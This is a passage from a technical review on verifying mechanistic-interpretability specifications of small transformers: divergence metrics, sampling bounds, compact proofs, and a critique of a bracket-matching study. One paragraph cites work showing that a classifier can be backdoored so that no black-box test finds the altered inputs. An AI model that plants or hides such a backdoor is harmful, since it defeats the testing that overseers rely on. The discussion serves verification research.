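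Flips also differ in how much they matter. At a divergence of about 0.10 nats and nearly equal flip rates, one way of deleting weights lowered a model's accuracy on GSM8K by 33.3 percentage points, while another raised it by 4.8 points. Liu and Huang (2026), in *SemanticFold*, found a similar mismatch between divergence and accuracy when they merged neighbouring vectors partway through a language model. Leaving the end of each prompt unmerged reduced the mean KL divergence relative to the original model from 1.404 to 0.527. Accuracy rose by 1.56 points, with a 95% interval from −3.11 to 6.22, so they could not show that it had recovered.

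### Means, maxima and match accuracy

A mean doesn't show how the errors are distributed, so it helps to report other summaries with it. The table below compares four hypothetical networks with a specification that gives one answer per position. Match accuracy is the share of strings on which the network and the specification make the same top prediction at every scored position. In this example, the strings have 50 positions and errors are independent.

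| Probability of the specified answer | Mean KL | 99.9th percentile | Maximum | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 everywhere | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 0.001 at one position in 69,000, otherwise 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 everywhere | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 100% |
| 0.001 at one position in 100, otherwise 1 | 0.069 | 6.9 | 6.9 | about 60% |

The first two networks have the same mean, and only the maximum reveals that the second sometimes contradicts the specification. If a specification claims to be exact, it is more natural to limit the maximum than the mean. When the divergence is below log 2 (0.69 nats) at every position, the specified answer always has more than half the probability, so every top prediction in the test agrees with the specification. This limit is much larger than 10⁻⁴, but it rules out mistakes that a limit on the mean allows. However,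 one bad position is enough to fail the test, and a larger test is more likely to include one. A percentile is more stable but misses anything rarer than its cut-off, as the second row shows.

The third network exceeds McCann's threshold by a factor of a thousand but never gives a different answer, while the fourth has a lower mean KL but is wrong on two strings in five. If the claim is only about which answers the network gives, match accuracy ranks these two correctly and mean KL does not. If the claim includes the network's confidence, match accuracy is too coarse, because it is the same whether the network gives an answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.9999.

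A low enough mean KL guarantees a high match accuracy. If at most one answer in 6,900 positions is wrong, no more than 0.9% of strings with 62 scored positions can contain a mistake. A high match accuracy does not guarantee a low mean KL. Huang and colleagues judge their extracted programs by match accuracy, with a threshold of 90%. On strings of 50 positions with independent errors, 90% would mean one wrong answer in about 475. For a specification that gives one answer per position, those mistakes alone would add at least 0.0015 nats to the mean KL, fifteen times McCann's KL threshold.

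## Choosing the inputs on which the two are compared

Mean divergence and match accuracy are averages over test strings, so both depend on which strings the tester chooses. The depth program that adds +1 and −1 is right on every well-nested string within the depth limit, but it gives a negative depth somewhere in about 90% of random strings of 62 brackets. Other specifications do well on random strings and badly on valid ones. Suppose a specification labels every string invalid from the 41st token on. A random string starts with an opening bracket half the time, and each later token keeps it valid with probability at most 2/3 (any opening bracket will do, but only one of the three closing brackets), so the chance that it is still valid after 41 tokens is below one in 20 million. From the 41st token on, this specification would therefore almost always agree with a perfect network on long random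 strings, but it would always be wrong on valid strings of the same length.

### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose a tester draws n strings independently and finds no disagreement. If the specification and the network disagree on a share p of the strings in that distribution, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np),

which falls to 5% when np = log 20, or about 3. With 95% confidence, the disagreement rate is therefore at most about 3/n. For 99.9% confidence the bound is 6.9/n. Ten million strings without a disagreement give 3 × 10⁻⁷ at the 95% level.

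There are about 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ strings of length 62 over six brackets. If the tester draws uniformly from them, a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the error rate still allows the two to disagree on 5 × 10⁴¹ strings. The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Finding no disagreements on random strings puts no useful limit on the error rate for valid ones, which make up at most 5 in 10¹⁸ of the random strings of this length.

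The n in this formula must be the number of independent draws, and positions within a string are not independent. The output at each position depends on the tokens before it, so mistakes come in runs. For example, once the simple depth program's count goes below zero, it stays too low for the rest of the string. Similarly, a string that becomes invalid stays invalid, so a network that misses the first violation may give the wrong validity output at every later position.

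For an average over m outputs from each of n strings, a standard correction gives the effective sample size as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same string. With 10,000 strings and 96 outputs each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 960,000 outputs to the equivalent of about 91,000 independent ones, and a correlation of 1 reduces them to 10,000.

McCann's bracket study gives the test size as 10⁷ samples in one place and 10⁴ strings per evaluation in another. If the specification and the transformer matched on all 10⁴ strings, that would bound the share of mismatched strings at 3 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times weaker than the bound for 10⁷. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using match accuracy, which scores each string as a single unit.

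### Random, valid and longer strings

McCann's training data was half valid strings and half random ones. A test on the same mixture would catch both of the faulty specifications above, but it would contain very few strings that stay valid for a long time and then become invalid. Suppose a specification checks whether a closing bracket has the right type only if its partner is at most 40 tokens back. This makes no difference on valid strings, because every closing bracket has the right type. It can make a difference on a random string only if the string is still valid after 41 tokens, which again happens less than once in 20 million. A test of ten million strings from the mixture would miss the faulty rule more than nine times in ten.

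A tester can fill this gap by taking valid strings and changing one bracket late in each. McCann did something similar for depth, with a separate test set of deep nests of one bracket type surrounded by shallow mixed pairs. Another set contained strings of 50 to 60 tokens, but the training data already went up to 62, so this set does not test whether the network's method carries over to new lengths. The network accepts at most 64 tokens, so it could not be tested on much longer strings. For networks that accept longer inputs, strings beyond the training lengths are a natural test of any program claimed to hold at every length.

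### A rule that random inputs rarely trigger

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) measures what happens when a specification omits a rule that the test sample never triggers. The paper studies code world models, which are programs that simulate an environment so that a planner can try actions before taking them. A language model writes the program, and the usual acceptance test compares the program's predictions with sampled runs of the real environment. The program corresponds to the specification, and the environment corresponds to the trained network.

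One environment is a cart on a track, with a small reward to the left and a large one to the right, behind a wall. Each test run starts near the middle and takes 80 random actions. Aguilar Martín removed the wall from the program, and its predictions remained exactly right on every run that does not touch the wall. If a fraction r of random runs touch the wall, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ.

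A planner that relies on the faulty program drives right and pushes against the wall until the run ends. Aguilar Martín puts the cost of this on a scale where 0 is the score of a planner with the correct program and 1 is the score of random actions. Multiplying the cost by the chance of a miss gives the expected harm:

| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 runs miss it | Cost of the missing rule | Expected harm |
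|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% | 1.03 | 0.0000002 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 3.6% | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Moving the wall away makes it much harder to find by chance but hardly changes the loss in score, because the planner heads for the wall every time. Losses above 1 need careful interpretation because a few lucky runs raise the average score of random actions. In a repeat with 100 paired runs, the misled planner beat random actions in 86. It clearly did worse than the correct planner, scoring almost nothing while the correct planner averaged about 17.8 points.

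A stricter tolerance does not help, because the faulty program makes no errors on the sampled runs. Similarly, lowering a KL threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would not expose a rule that no test string triggers. Aguilar Martín proves more generally that if two models agree on every sampled input, any score that depends only on their outputs for those inputs is the same for both. A preference for one model must therefore be based on something other than those outputs.

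If an author revises a program until it fits a set of runs, a perfect score on those runs is not independent evidence. Testing the program on a fresh sample helps somewhat. With the wall at position 8, adding 40 new runs reduces the chance of missing the wall from 63% to 40%.

Aguilar Martín also had language models write the programs from sampled runs. For the cart and a similar pendulum, every sample without a collision led to a program that lacked the rule, passed the test and misled the planner. When the sample did include a collision, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 cases. No model wrote the exact rule for a two-dimensional obstacle in 156 attempts across two model families, so a model can miss a rule even when the sample contains the evidence for it. Four of the programs by the GPT-5 models included a nonexistent barrier that their samples could not rule out,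 and three of the four also passed on a fresh sample.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) found the same problem in a small chess variant. A tiebreak rule gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A sample of forty random games has a 36% chance of including none that the rule decides. A program without the rule was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner considered, but that average hid the few errors that mattered. The planner won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% in an equal match.

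Both studies accepted programs on small samples. About 117 random games would have reduced the chance of missing the tiebreak to 5%, and a test with millions of strings would almost certainly include cases where a rule this common applies. Aguilar Martín also had to search for a rule that was rare in random play but still important. Of six other rules tried in Connect Four and the chess variant, the four that strongly affected competent play came up in 12% to 75% of random games. In small games with complete rules, programs that passed the random test were also right, or very nearly right, on the positions that planners reached. Random inputs are a reasonable test when they resemble the inputs that matter, but a tester with only random inputs cannot check whether they do.

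### Inputs that separate two specifications

A tester comparing two rival specifications can learn more from one string on which they disagree than from millions of random ones. For example, one specification ignores bracket types when a closing bracket's partner is more than 40 tokens back. It classifies the 42-token string consisting of "(", twenty copies of "[]", and "]" as valid, while the full rule classifies it as invalid. Running the network on this string shows which of the two it follows there.

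Finding strings on which two specifications differ often takes little compute, because the tester can run both specifications on many candidate strings and run the network only on those that separate them. When the specifications output probabilities, the tester can look for the inputs on which those probabilities diverge most. In the Mess3 example, a run of four 0s separates Bayes' rule from the constrained rule, but a single 0 does not.

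Aguilar Martín shows how much the choice of inputs can matter, using Beacon, a small game with hidden information. A player's program has to work out which hidden states are consistent with what the player has seen. A deliberately faulty version made no errors in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent planner produced 4 errors in 8,190 checks, enough to reject the program. A search for disagreements, done without the planner, found one after examining 17 states. Both methods needed a trusted version of the game to compare against. The comparison is easy with a trained network, because the tester can run the network on any string, but someone still has to think of the rival rule or search a very large space for it.

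If the input space is small enough, the tester can run every input. There are 1.7 million strings of eight brackets. No position in the bracket network attends to later ones, so running all of these strings also covers every shorter string. This takes fewer runs than a sample of ten million and leaves no sampling error for these lengths. But a string of eight brackets cannot go deeper than eight levels, so this test cannot show what the network does when the depth exceeds its cap.

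For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a program written by a language model on all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 moves, and found no errors that could affect play. The program did list moves as legal in 880 finished positions, but a planner never requests moves for those. Even a modest game can be too large to check exhaustively. The board game Trike has more than 3 million reachable positions on a board of side six.

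Testing by inputs alone can also miss a difference that someone has hidden on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person can alter a classifier so that no efficient procedure with access only to its answers can find an input where the altered and original versions differ.

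### Proving a bound over all inputs

Someone who has a network's weights can try to prove how it behaves on inputs that nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for Max-of-K, a task in which a network must output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, each input was four numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 networks each had one attention head and no MLP, and differed only in their seed. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs. The correct answer also serves as the specification here, so a lower bound on accuracy is a lower bound on how often the network and the specification agree.

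The researchers worked out one network's mechanism, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The head's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in a number, so after softmax a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is 1 smaller. The head then copies what it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

Running a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy and counts as a proof, though a very long one. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. They shortened the proof by showing that many inputs need no separate check. Because the head outputs a weighted average, its answer on four numbers must be right if it is right on every simpler input that uses only those numbers, keeps the same maximum and last number, and includes at most one other distinct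 number. Checking these simpler inputs takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input, and it guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

Shorter proofs rely more on the mechanism. One approach groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes that the most harmful of them is present. Another replaces the matrix behind the attention scores with its largest component, which is about 620 times larger than the next. Combining such choices gave 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

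| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Use a cheaper bound for the error in the attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

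The bounds get looser because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose an output is the sum of y and −y, where y is either 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but a proof that bounds each term separately gets a minimum of 0 + (−1) = −1, which would require y to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Gross and colleagues move the shared part of two such terms into one place before taking the minimum. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%. Small errors can also add up across matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless.

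The quality of an explanation also affects the bound. Among proofs that keep only the largest component of the attention matrix, bounds tended to be tighter for networks in which that component was more dominant. A proof thus tests the mechanism as well as the outputs, because omitting something important from the description weakens the guarantee.

A sample of a few thousand random inputs would give a tighter estimate of average accuracy than the 95.3% proof, but the proof has no sampling error and covers inputs that nobody has run. Its 95.3% is still an average over uniformly random inputs, and the missing 4.7% could all lie in one rare group. The copying step reliably favours the right number only above about 6, which suggests testing the inputs with no number larger than 6. These make up 0.014% of the total, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 87% of the time, but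 there are only 2,401 of them, so it is easy to run them all.

Later work applied compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for which earlier papers had proposed two different algorithms. It turned its own explanation and the earlier ones into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to an MLP layer, which the Max-of-K networks lacked. It aimed to bound the layer's behaviour from its weights, using computation that grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs rather than with their product.

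In all this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a more general method based on crosscoders, which describe a network's activity at many layers with one shared set of features. The main test was on a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but for the whole model the errors are still too large for the bound to be informative.

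Other researchers prove narrower claims. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most weight, for one input and every small change to it within a stated limit. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) covers inputs of any length, for a two-layer transformer that recognises well-nested strings with one type of bracket. It derives the network's behaviour from equations for each component and shows that a string is well nested exactly when two of the final numbers are zero. That network's weights came from a published construction, with no training.

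## A bracket-matching transformer tested against a threshold of 10⁻⁴

McCann, an independent researcher, published the bracket study as a preprint in May 2026. Much of it is about how networks from different seeds relate to one another, but it starts from a proposal for checking specifications. Under this proposal, anyone who claims to know how a trained network works writes the claim down as a specification and sets thresholds for four measurements before taking them. The first trial of this procedure used the two-layer Dyck-3 network, which has outputs for token, depth and validity.

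| Criterion | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Mean KL(specification‖network) over strings, positions and outputs | below 10⁻⁴ |
| Parametric | Mean squared difference between the two sets of weights after alignment, for the worst-matching matrix | below 10⁻³ |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of fixing one component's activity at its average | above 0.99 |
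| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured rises in loss when one component is ablated | above 0.99 |

The parametric criterion needs an alignment step because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. Reordering the heads in a layer, reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the outputs unchanged. So does rotating the whole residual stream, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates too. Before the weights are compared, a search looks for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that bring the two networks closest together.

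The causal criterion concerns the connections in the specification. If the specification has the right internal structure, it should predict how the network's output changes when a connection carries only its average value. The predictive criterion concerns which components the network can do without. Two networks might contain the same circuit, but removing a head might do less damage in one because it has a backup copy. Both criteria use Pearson correlation, which ignores scale. Predictions that were all ten times too small would still score 1, so the criteria test the pattern of effects across components but not their size.

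McCann's reasons for choosing 10⁻⁴, which concern new disagreements and logit noise, are weak. Fixing thresholds in advance is easier to justify, because a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. In a post about the preprint, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann says that all four thresholds were set before there were any results.

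### Changes to the plan

The thresholds stayed the same, but several of the things they applied to did not.

| Part of the study | Original plan | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A RASP program compiled with Tracr | The trained network with its normalisation gains folded in |
| Method of predicting causal effects | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
| Size of the behavioural test | 10⁸ samples | 10⁷ samples |
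| Penalty on weights during training | L1 | Weight decay |

McCann calls the change of penalty the project's "one deviation" from the plan, but the preprint describes three others. It also mentions a "corrected definition" of the behavioural criterion without explaining what needed correcting.

The test was smaller because of computing time. McCann estimates that the sampling error at 10⁷ samples is well below 5% of the reported value, although the preprint also mentions evaluations of only 10⁴ strings. If that estimate is right, chance does not explain a miss of 74%.

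The change of specification matters most. When the hand-written specification, with its 3 heads and 15 neurons, disagreed with the trained network, McCann made the network the specification instead, and does not report a divergence for the hand-written version. McCann's worry that a written program reflects its author more than the network is reasonable, but we test a specification to find out whether its author was right. Unlike the folded network, the hand-written specification could have given wrong answers or wrongly predicted what happens when someone removes a head.

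### Criteria that a folded network cannot fail

The parametric difference between the folded network and the original is zero by construction. The two causal checks also pass automatically, as a little calculus shows.

Let a be the activity of one component on some input, such as the vector that a head adds to the stream, and let m be the average of that activity over the dataset. Replacing a with m changes the loss L by L(m) − L(a). Attribution patching estimates this change from the slope of the loss at a:

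L(m) − L(a) ≈ ∇L(a) · (m − a).

Attribution patching takes little compute because one pass through the network gives the slopes for all components. But training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where the slope is close to zero. Suppose that L(a) = a², and that a = 0.01 is replaced with m = 3. The slope at a is 0.02, so the estimated change in loss is about 0.06, but the true change is about 9. McCann found errors of this kind in practice. Across the five seeds, the correlation between estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and was negative in three. The method did no better on Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers. Replacing the first layer's activity with its average raised the loss by 6.04 nats, but the estimated increase was 0.15.

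Integrated gradients fix the estimate by adding up the slope along the whole path from a to m:

∫ ∇L(a + t(m − a)) · (m − a) dt = L(m) − L(a), with t running from 0 to 1.

The two sides are always equal by the fundamental theorem of calculus. McCann approximated the integral with 32 points and obtained correlations of 0.9996 and 0.9997 on the main network. A lower value would have meant that 32 points were too few or that the code had a bug. Using the folded network for the predictions would not help, since removing a head from it has the same effect as removing that head from the original. McCann says all this and asks readers to treat the passes as checks on the machinery.

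The original causal criterion therefore failed on every seed, and its replacement could not fail. The original wouldn't have tested a specification either, because attribution patching takes its slopes from the trained network. A high correlation would have shown only that the approximation was good.

None of the four measurements uses the labels on the folded network. McCann's evidence for the labels comes instead from weight sizes, regressions of the residual stream on task features, and ablations. Removing the head labelled as the depth counter raises the loss by 23.00, more than removing any other head. This shows how much the network depends on that head, but the total loss doesn't show whether the depth output is what got worse. Weight sizes are less reliable evidence, because two heads in the second layer have output matrices about as large as those of important heads, yet removing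 either one changes the loss by less than 10⁻⁴.

### What the behavioural figure measures

McCann considers the behavioural criterion the only substantive test on a single network. The main network scored 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ nats, which McCann reports as a near-miss of the 10⁻⁴ threshold. The test compared the network with the correct answers instead of the specification's outputs, so this score is the network's cross-entropy. It would have been the same if nobody had folded the network or labelled any part of it.

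McCann also writes out the algorithm that the labels describe:

1. A head in the first layer averages +1 for opening and −1 for closing brackets.
2. Another head finds the "family of nearest opener of same family", where a family is a type of bracket.
3. The first MLP layer multiplies the average by the number of tokens and sorts the result into nine depths. It also flags a closing bracket if its type differs from the type found in step 2.
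4. A head in the second layer averages the flags, and the second MLP layer marks the string as invalid if the average is above zero.

Followed literally, these steps fail on "([)]". At the third token, the nearest opening bracket of the same type is "(", so the types agree and the algorithm flags nothing, although this token already breaks the nesting. It also flags nothing at the fourth token, so it accepts the string. The trained network rarely makes such mistakes. Its divergence on the validity output is low enough that it can be wrong at no more than one position in about 5,700, and random strings contain many crossed brackets like these. Either the wording of step 2 is imprecise or the network does something that the steps leave out.

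The depth step raises a similar question. It uses the averaging program, which returns 0 for ")(" even though that string has one unmatched opening bracket. Yet the network gets depth wrong at no more than one position in about 1,900, on a test that includes many random strings. Either the training labels count depth differently once a string has become invalid, or the network does something beyond averaging. Running the written steps alongside the network would have exposed both problems.

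The behavioural figure does contain information about the trained networks. The table gives this figure for all five seeds, in units of 10⁻⁴ nats, first by output and then by type of test string.

| Seed | Mean | Token | Depth | Validity | Training mixture | Deep nests | 50–60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (main network) | 1.74 | 0.375 | 3.63 | 1.22 | 2.42 | 0.168 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.374 | 6.93 | 2.31 | 4.57 | 0.214 | 4.50 |
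| 2 | 4.40 | 0.347 | 10.1 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 0.638 | 6.21 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.337 | 3.73 | 1.35 | 2.50 | 0.142 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 0.257 | 4.62 | 1.81 | 3.23 | 0.110 | 3.11 |

All five networks miss the threshold, and the main one comes closest. Its result depends on the mix of test strings. It would pass by a factor of six on deep nests alone and fail by a factor of 2.4 on the training mixture. The overall figure is close to the plain average of the three sets, so leaving out the deep nests would have made the failure clearer.

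Depth accounts for about 70% of the main network's total. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann attributes the miss "exclusively" to the depth counter. This is slightly overstated, because the validity output on its own also exceeds 10⁻⁴. But with a perfect depth output, the mean would have been 0.53 × 10⁻⁴, well below the threshold.

According to McCann, the depth errors come from the first MLP layer. This layer has to turn a continuous quantity into nine separate depths, but its neurons switch on gradually, so the network divides its probability between two depths near the boundary between them. This is plausible. If it is right, there should be more error late in a string, because one level of depth changes the average by only 1/n after n tokens. About 27% of the positions in the set of strings of 50 to 60 tokens come after the 40th, compared with 13% in the training mixture, yet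 the main network's divergence is almost the same on both. This comparison is rough because it combines all three outputs and the two sets may contain different shares of random strings.

A second experiment better supports the idea that the boundaries depend on position. When McCann restricted training to strings of at most 48 tokens, depth accuracy on strings of 50 to 60 tokens fell from 99.99% to about 95%. McCann attributes the drop to the neurons' boundaries being tied to the positions seen in training. A specification that multiplies the average by the number of tokens would show no such drop, because multiplication works at any length. This suggests that the network has learned something closer to a set of boundaries fitted to familiar positions than to multiplication.

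McCann adds that the folded network inherits the soft boundaries exactly. If it does, the boundaries can't cause any divergence between the folded network and the original. They can only explain why the network differs from the correct answers.

The logit gaps vary between answers, but if they were all equal, a miss by a factor of 1.74 would mean a shortfall of log 1.74, or 0.55, on a gap of about 9. Multiplying all the network's logits by 1.06 would then close the difference without changing any answer. At 99.99% accuracy, however, about one depth answer in 10,000 is wrong, and each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 nats. These errors contribute at least 0.7 × 10⁻⁴, about a fifth of the depth figure, and larger logits would increase that contribution.

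The training recipe also affects the result. McCann stopped training 10,000 steps after accuracy first passed 99.99%, or at 60,000 steps if that came sooner. McCann also dropped the L1 penalty, which would have ruled out a pass. A different stopping rule or penalty could turn a near-miss into a pass or a clear failure, even with the same specification.

### A damaged copy as a control

To show that the criteria can catch a bad match, McCann used a decoy, the damaged copy that merges neighbouring depths. Its divergence was 0.226, compared with 2.32 × 10⁻⁴ for the intact network on the same 100,000 samples. The intact network's divergence is higher here than in the main test, probably because these samples came from the training mixture, on which its divergence is 2.42 × 10⁻⁴.

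The decoy gets about half of its depth answers wrong, so an ordinary accuracy check would also have caught it. The decoy therefore does not show that the criteria can detect a network that gives the right answers by a different method. A control for that would keep the outputs and change the mechanism, for example by replacing a part that multiplies with one that makes eight comparisons. A folded network with two labels swapped would be a simpler control for the labels, and it would pass all four criteria.

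McCann mainly credits the parametric criterion, which was 0 for the intact network and 0.357 for the decoy, but the zero comes from comparing the network with itself. The networks trained from the four other seeds all work, yet their weight errors relative to the main network were between 0.49 and 0.58 after a basic alignment and between 0.26 and 0.30 after a better one. The decoy's error falls between those ranges, so this measure does not clearly distinguish a network that has lost half of its depth information from four intact ones.

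### Comparing networks from different seeds

Only the comparisons between seeds give every criterion a real chance of failing, and McCann treats them as the substantive test. Seed 0, the main network, was trained from a random start. Seeds 1 to 4 reused its trained input and output weights, which were kept frozen, and everything in between was trained from scratch. McCann then aligned each of the four with the folded main network and applied the criteria again.

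| Pair of seeds | KL divergence | Largest weight error | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 5.28 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.279 | 0.694 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.280 | 0.541 |
| 0 and 3 | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.298 | 0.631 |
| 0 and 4 | 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.264 | 0.524 |
| Threshold | below 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻³ | above 0.99 |

Three of the four pairs pass on behaviour, but all four fail every other criterion. The last column covers both causal criteria because McCann measured them the same way here, by ablating each of the ten components (eight heads and two MLP layers).

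McCann does not state which two distributions the KL column compares, but they can be inferred from the figures. Seed 1 has a divergence of 3.20 × 10⁻⁴ from the correct answers, and alignment does not change a network's outputs. If the specification side were the correct answers, the first row would repeat that figure. The first row's value is six times lower, so both sides must be the output probabilities of trained networks. The column is therefore a proper comparison between a specification and a network, with one trained network serving as the specification of another. These passes and the main network's near-miss come from measuring different things.

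The networks from seeds 0 and 4 are at least seven times closer to each other than either is to the correct answers. Their predictions must be uncertain in mostly the same places and to a similar degree, which fits McCann's view that the depth errors come from the architecture the networks share. The frozen output weights might also have made them alike, but they can't be the whole reason, because McCann trained five more networks with no weights in common and again three of four pairs passed, with the fourth at 1.67 × 10⁻⁴.

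The weight errors are harder to interpret, because a search that misses the best alignment overstates them. The basic search started from 16 random orderings of the heads, with and without a rotation of the residual stream. It fell well short of the best alignment, since adding a step that gradually adjusts the rotation cut the errors roughly in half. McCann argues that the remaining error is real disagreement, because the same search aligns the main network with itself almost perfectly, with an error of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A harder check would be to scramble the main network with a random rotation, reordering and rescaling, then test whether the search can undo those changes. McCann mentions no such check and doesn't report how far apart two unrelated networks with weights of this size would be.

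Rotating one network's residual stream to line up its inner layers also rotates its input and output matrices. These were frozen and identical in both networks, so a rotation that reduces the error in the inner layers adds error in these matrices. McCann acknowledges this and suggests a different criterion that would ignore such rotations. Some of the remaining error also comes from heads that the networks don't use, since training doesn't push their weights to be similar. Even so, the errors are more than 250 times the threshold, and the largest are in the second MLP layer, which the networks do use.

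McCann attributes the failures to networks from different seeds computing the same function in rotated coordinates. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An autoencoder trained on seed 0 reconstructs the other seeds' inner activity worse than predicting the average vector would. With a single fitted rotation applied first, it recovers 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance. However, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activity reach 94% to 98%, so matching those two statistics is enough for most of that score. Individual dictionary entries give a stricter test. After rotation, their activity on the same inputs correlates at 0.27 to 0.74 between seeds, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 within seed 0. Rotation seems to account for much of the difference between seeds,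 but some of it remains.

Rotation cannot explain the low correlations of effects, because replacing a head's output with its average has the same effect on the final answer whatever coordinates describe the residual stream. The search may instead have paired the wrong heads. Ablation effects in the main network range from 0 to 23, so a single head can dominate the correlation. If one head had all the effect in each network, pairing it with the wrong partner would lower the correlation from 1 to about −0.1. Another possibility is that the components really do matter by different amounts in different networks. The main network has two heads that carry weaker copies of the depth and family signals, and another seed could divide the work differently between the main heads and the copies while following the same algorithm. A low correlation would then reflect redundancy and have little bearing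 on whether the written steps are right.

It would take little compute to try all 576 ways of matching the heads of two such networks layer by layer and see how high the correlation gets, or to run the original 15-neuron specification against the network. *Features of SAEs are universal* links to the code and gives a running time of about nine hours on one consumer graphics card. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of the study, and McCann does not seem to have revised it.

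## Short programs extracted from trained transformers

Huang and colleagues extracted programs from small GPT-2-style networks and reported how closely the programs matched the networks. They had trained the networks on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. McCann did not report how closely a short program matched the bracket network.

The researchers wanted to test a conjecture about length generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs longer than any in its training data. The conjecture is that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If they generalise because they contain such a program, it should be possible to extract it. The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they tried many sizes and settings and kept the network that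 did best on long inputs, along with some others for comparison.

The earlier *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) made extraction easier by training a modified transformer that converts directly into readable code, whereas Huang and colleagues start from ordinary transformers.

### Rewriting the weights as a program

Their language, D-RASP, has two starting variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token or position it is. The network's starting vector at position i is then

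x(i) = E token(i) + P pos(i),

where the columns of E and P are the vectors that the network has learned for tokens and positions. An attention head in the first layer scores position j from position i as x(i)ᵀ M x(j), where M is a product of two of the head's matrices. Substituting the sum for x gives four terms:

token(i)ᵀ (EᵀME) token(j) + token(i)ᵀ (EᵀMP) pos(j) + pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀME) token(j) + pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀMP) pos(j).

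Each term becomes one select operation. The matrix EᵀME has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly an opening bracket attends to a closing one. M can't be read this way because its rows and columns are coordinates of the residual stream, which usually have no individual meaning. The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program: four selects, two aggregates, one operation for the MLP, five projections onto logits and a final softmax.

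The expansion also requires layer normalisation to be linear, so Huang and colleagues replace its input-dependent rescaling with multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to keep the network's outputs close to the original. This change preserves the behaviour of only some networks. If the changed network matches the original on fewer than 90% of inputs, extraction normally fails at this step.

### Pruning and named operations

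To shorten the program, they give every connection in the network a gate with an adjustable probability of staying open. Training then adjusts the gates to minimise

KL(original‖pruned) + λ × (expected number of connections kept).

The divergence takes the network as its first argument, the opposite of McCann's choice. A closed gate passes on a learned constant, the same at every position, so the connection carries no information about the input. A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less well. The researchers try many values of λ and select the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

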